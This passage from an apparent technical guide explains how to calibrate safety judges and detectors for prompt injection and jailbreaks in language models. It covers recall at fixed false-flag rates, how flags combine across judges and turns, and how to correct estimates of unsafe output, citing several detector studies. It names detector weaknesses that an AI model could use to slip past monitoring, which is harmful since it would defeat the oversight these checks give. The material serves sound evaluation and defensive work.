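| Word frequencies plus indicators for suspicious phrases | 0.778 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 14.3% |
| RoBERTa plus a rule-based score | 0.745 | 10.1% | 43.0% | 51.6% |

The first detector has the higher AUROC, but the second catches nine times as many attacks at a 5 percent false-flag rate. AUROC is the average recall over all false-flag rates from 0 to 100 percent, so the range up to 5 percent can add at most 0.05 to it. The first detector's AUROC is 0.778, which means it must average about 85 percent recall at false-flag rates above 10 percent, compared with about 80 percent or less for the second. A service with a 5 percent budget can't run either detector at those rates.

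The first detector fails at low false-flag rates because it scores many harmless prompts higher than most attacks. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor probability calibration largely explains why detectors with a good AUROC fail at these rates, though they note that they ran no calibration study. That explanation doesn't fit these figures, because they read recall off the ROC curve, which temperature or Platt scaling would leave unchanged.

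The thresholds come from the test set's own ROC curve, so the figures measure how well the detectors separate the classes, not how a threshold fixed in advance would perform. The study's validation set has only 41 benign items, fewer than the 59 needed to guarantee a false-flag rate of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The best-performing detector also depends on the test collection. On a more conventional collection, LLM Guard, a publicly available scanner, caught 33.3 percent of injections at a 5 percent false-flag rate, more than any of the study's own detectors. On the NotInject collection it caught 0.3 percent, or one attack in 339. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model had the highest recall on NotInject, 60.0 percent, but its standard deviation over the three training versions was 36.9 points, so its lead is unreliable.

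### When any flag counts

Operators often run several judges and block an item if any of them flags it. The combined false-flag rate is then at least that of the worst judge and at most the sum of all their rates. For five judges at 5 percent each, it lies between 5 and 25 percent. If their errors are independent, it is

$$1 - (1-0.05)^5 = 22.6\%.$$

The same arithmetic applies when one judge checks every turn of a conversation. If errors on different turns are independent, a judge with a 5 percent false-flag rate per turn flags 64 percent of benign 20-turn conversations at least once. The true rate could be much lower because errors are usually correlated. A harmless conversation about poisons, for example, may look suspicious throughout.

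The evaluator should therefore calibrate on the highest score in each benign conversation, as with documents checked window by window. If errors were independent, a 5 percent false-flag rate per conversation would require a rate of about 0.26 percent per turn. Measuring a rate that low takes far more than a few hundred benign turns.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports false alarms per conversation for about 1,000 ordinary chatbot sessions of 2 to 16 user turns. Two detectors raised no alarms. A third flagged 11.6 or 20.0 percent of the conversations, depending on which of two versions of a benchmark was used to set its threshold. All the thresholds were set to target 90 percent recall on that benchmark, so the detectors ran at different false-flag rates and can't be ranked at a common budget from these figures.

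### A detector with three signals

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how false flags add up in a detector that flags a prompt if any of three signals crosses its threshold. Diffusion language models start from a fully masked response and fill it in over many steps. One signal compares the probability of refusal words with that of compliant words before the first step. The other two track how fast the model's predictions change as it fills in the text.

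With each of its three signals set to flag 5 percent of 450 benign prompts, the detector as a whole flagged about 14 percent. Independent errors would give 14.3 percent, so the signals evidently had few false flags in common.

Bach and colleagues then applied a Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the three signals a third of the budget. They describe a 5 percent target as guaranteed, but the combined rate was 5.1 percent on both models they report. Rounding probably explains the small excess. Each signal's share of the budget on 450 prompts is 7.5 flags. If the 5.1 percent refers to the same 450 prompts, the signals flagged 23 in total, so at least one signal must have flagged eight or more. Rounding each share down to seven would have kept the total at 21 or fewer.

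The correction also gives part of the budget to signals that don't help. On the model LLaDA-8B, one signal distinguishes DIJA attack prompts from benign ones well (AUROC 0.89), but the other two rank DIJA prompts below most benign ones. Two thirds of the budget therefore goes to signals that rarely catch this attack, and the combined detector caught 8 percent of DIJA prompts at the 5 percent false-flag target.

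An alternative is to merge the signals into one score and calibrate that. Bach and colleagues rescaled each signal by its mean and standard deviation on benign prompts, took the largest of the three values and set a single threshold on it. They also tried logistic regression, which learns a weight for each signal from labelled attacks. These are the recalls at a 10 percent target:

| Model and attack | Separate thresholds | Largest value | Logistic regression |
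|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 78.0% |

Calibrating one threshold on the largest value used the full 10 percent false-flag budget, while separate thresholds used about 9 percent. It never lowered recall, but raised it by at most 2.5 points. Bach and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the detector's good AUROC and its poor recall to the Bonferroni correction, but this small gain suggests that the correction does not explain most of it. Logistic regression helped much more on LLaDA, but it needs labelled attacks and did worse on Dream-7B, where one signal already caught nearly every attack.

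### Majority and unanimous votes

Requiring several judges to agree lowers the false-flag rate, but how much depends on how many errors they share. The table assumes five judges, each with a 5 percent false-flag rate. The middle column shows a hypothetical case in which all five judges wrongly flag the same 3 percent of benign items and their other errors are independent.

| Rule | Independent errors | 3% fool every judge | Highest possible |
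|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 22.6% | 12.6% | 25% |
| At least three flags | 0.1% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| All five flags | under 0.001% | 3.0% | 5% |

A majority vote of five judges can exceed the 5 percent false-flag budget even though every judge meets it. The judges' false flags add up to 25 percent of the number of benign items, and a majority needs at least three flags on the same item, so its false-flag rate can be at most 25/3, or 8.3 percent. A unanimous vote can't exceed the lowest individual false-flag rate, but it greatly reduces recall. If each judge catches 80 percent of harmful items and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches 94 percent and a unanimous vote catches 33 percent.

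LLM judges do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel held about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put ten judges of preferences between responses at 3.5 independent ones. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.206, which gives

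$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9 \times 0.206} = 3.5.$$

Choosing judges from different families or giving them different prompts didn't remove the dependence. Neither study tested safety judges, whose correlations could be higher or lower, so an evaluator has to measure the combined rate.

The combined decision can have its own threshold, just as a single judge does. The evaluator first converts each judge's score to the benign rank introduced earlier, on which a low value is suspicious. For a majority vote of five judges, the combined score is the third-lowest rank, because at least three judges have a rank at or below a cut-off exactly when the third-lowest rank is at or below it. The combined score is the lowest rank for the any-flag rule and the highest rank for a unanimous vote.

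The evaluator then finds the loosest cut-off on this combined score that keeps the false-flag rate within 5 percent. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge in a five-judge majority vote could have a false-flag rate of about 19 percent, and the panel would still falsely flag only about 5 percent of benign items. The evaluator should compute the ranks on one set of benign items and set the cut-off on another. A panel is worth its extra cost only if it catches more than its best member does alone at a 5 percent false-flag rate.

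### Estimating how often a model is unsafe

Evaluators also use judges to estimate how much of a model's output is unsafe. The raw flag rate is a biased estimate, because it includes false flags and leaves out misses. With recall written as TPR and the false-flag rate as FPR, rearranging the earlier formula for the overall flag rate gives the true unsafe share, π:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

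Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. If a judge with a 5 percent FPR and an 80 percent TPR flags 11 percent of a model's responses, the corrected estimate is (11 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 8 percent. This judge's flag rate overstates the true share when that share is below 20 percent and understates it when it is above.

The formula has to use the realised FPR at the frozen threshold, not the budget. If the judge's true rate were 7 percent, the estimate would fall to 5.5 percent.

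Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that covers uncertainty in the flag rate and in both error rates. For the 8 percent estimate, three invented sample sizes, each with 100 harmful items to measure the TPR, give these results:

| Responses judged | Benign items used to measure the FPR | 95% interval for the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
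| 1,000 | 200 | 2.8% to 12.4% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.4% to 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0% to 11.4% |

Labelling 800 more benign items narrows the interval more than judging 9,000 more responses, because most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR.

The correction breaks down when the TPR is close to the FPR, because it divides by the difference between them. In a test by Fiedler, Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B had answered biology questions correctly, and the difference was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. That interval includes zero, so the judge may have done no better than chance, in which case no correction would help.

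A flag rate below the FPR gives a negative estimate. The study of AI reviewers sets such estimates to zero, which is harmless if the true share is tiny but misleading if the judge misses the problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that handle transactions flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula gives zero or less there, whatever the two rates are. The same study warns against mixing units. Its recall of about 20 percent is the share of failure patterns caught, while its flag rate is the share of turns flagged, so the correction can give only a rough order of magnitude.

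Error rates measured on one model's responses may also be wrong for another's. Suppose two models each give unsafe responses 8 percent of the time, but the judge catches 80 percent of the first model's unsafe responses and only 50 percent of the second's, perhaps because those are subtler. With a 5 percent false-flag rate, the judge flags 11 percent of the first model's responses and 8.6 percent of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's TPR gives estimated unsafe rates of 8 and 4.8 percent, so the second model looks much safer than it is.

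Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of positive cases changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. That condition failed badly in Fiedler's biology test, where the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, four times the gap for Gemma. Sharing one calibration between the models produced a confidently negative estimate of the accuracy difference, although the true difference was positive. Evaluators comparing models should therefore label some responses from each one.

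### Testing whether a model is below a limit

A developer may need to show that less than, say, 10 percent of a model's output is unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn that limit, α, into a limit on the judge's flag rate:

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha = 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 12.5\%.$$

They then subtract a margin for the uncertainty in the flag rate, the TPR and the FPR. With 1,000 judged responses, 200 benign items and 100 harmful ones, the model passes at 95 percent confidence only if its flag rate is below 9.6 percent. A flag rate of 11 percent fails, even though the corrected estimate is 8 percent. With 10,000 responses and 1,000 benign items, the cut-off would be 11.2 percent, so the same model would pass.

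Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly passing a model is at most 5 percent plus terms that shrink as the samples grow, though they describe the error control as guaranteed for finite samples. They acknowledge that the method uses normal approximations, which are less accurate when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare.

Their other main result is a condition for when the judge is worth using at all. If the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the model's output, those labels alone already estimate the unsafe share. With many judged responses, adding the judge makes the test more powerful only if

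$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{\pi(1-\pi)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{\pi} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-\pi}\right].$$

When π is 8 percent, the left side of the condition is 0.56 for the example judge and the right side is 0.84, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. If the FPR were 1 percent and the TPR stayed the same, the sides would be 0.62 and 0.39, and the judge would help. A threshold set at a 5 percent FPR to compare judges can therefore be a poor choice for measuring rare harm. The condition doesn't apply if someone assembled the harmful and benign items separately, because their proportions are then unrelated to the model's behavior.

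Prediction-powered inference also combines human labels with a judge. It starts from the human-labelled unsafe rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full sample and on the labelled sample. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges. Their method has the advantage of showing whether the judge's FPR or its TPR is the problem.

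### Checking someone else's calibration

A published threshold should come with enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation. The example column uses invented test results for judge A.

| Item | Example for judge A | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Score and direction | Rating from 0 to 10, higher means more harmful | Only "safe" or "unsafe" stored |
| Tie rule | Flag at 6 or above, no random flagging | "At least" in calibration, "greater than" in use |
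| Benign source and size | 200 messages from the service's logs, labelled by two people | Calibration items written for training, or duplicated in the test set |
| Budget and threshold | At most 5%; lowest feasible threshold, 6; the next score down, 5, gives 6% | A rounded threshold, or one that could be lower within the budget |
| Realised false-flag rate | 9 of 200 new benign items, 4.5% (95% interval 2.1% to 8.4%) | Only the budget reported, or a rate that no whole number of items could give |
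| Recall | 71 of 100 harmful items (61% to 80%) | AUROC or F1 instead of recall |
| Combination | One judge, one message at a time | Rates per judge or per turn for a system that blocks whole conversations |
| Versions | Dated model name, full prompt, date of the run | A model name that always points to the latest version |
| Missing scores | None of 500 items; the service would block unscored ones | Errors stored as 0, or totals that differ between judges |
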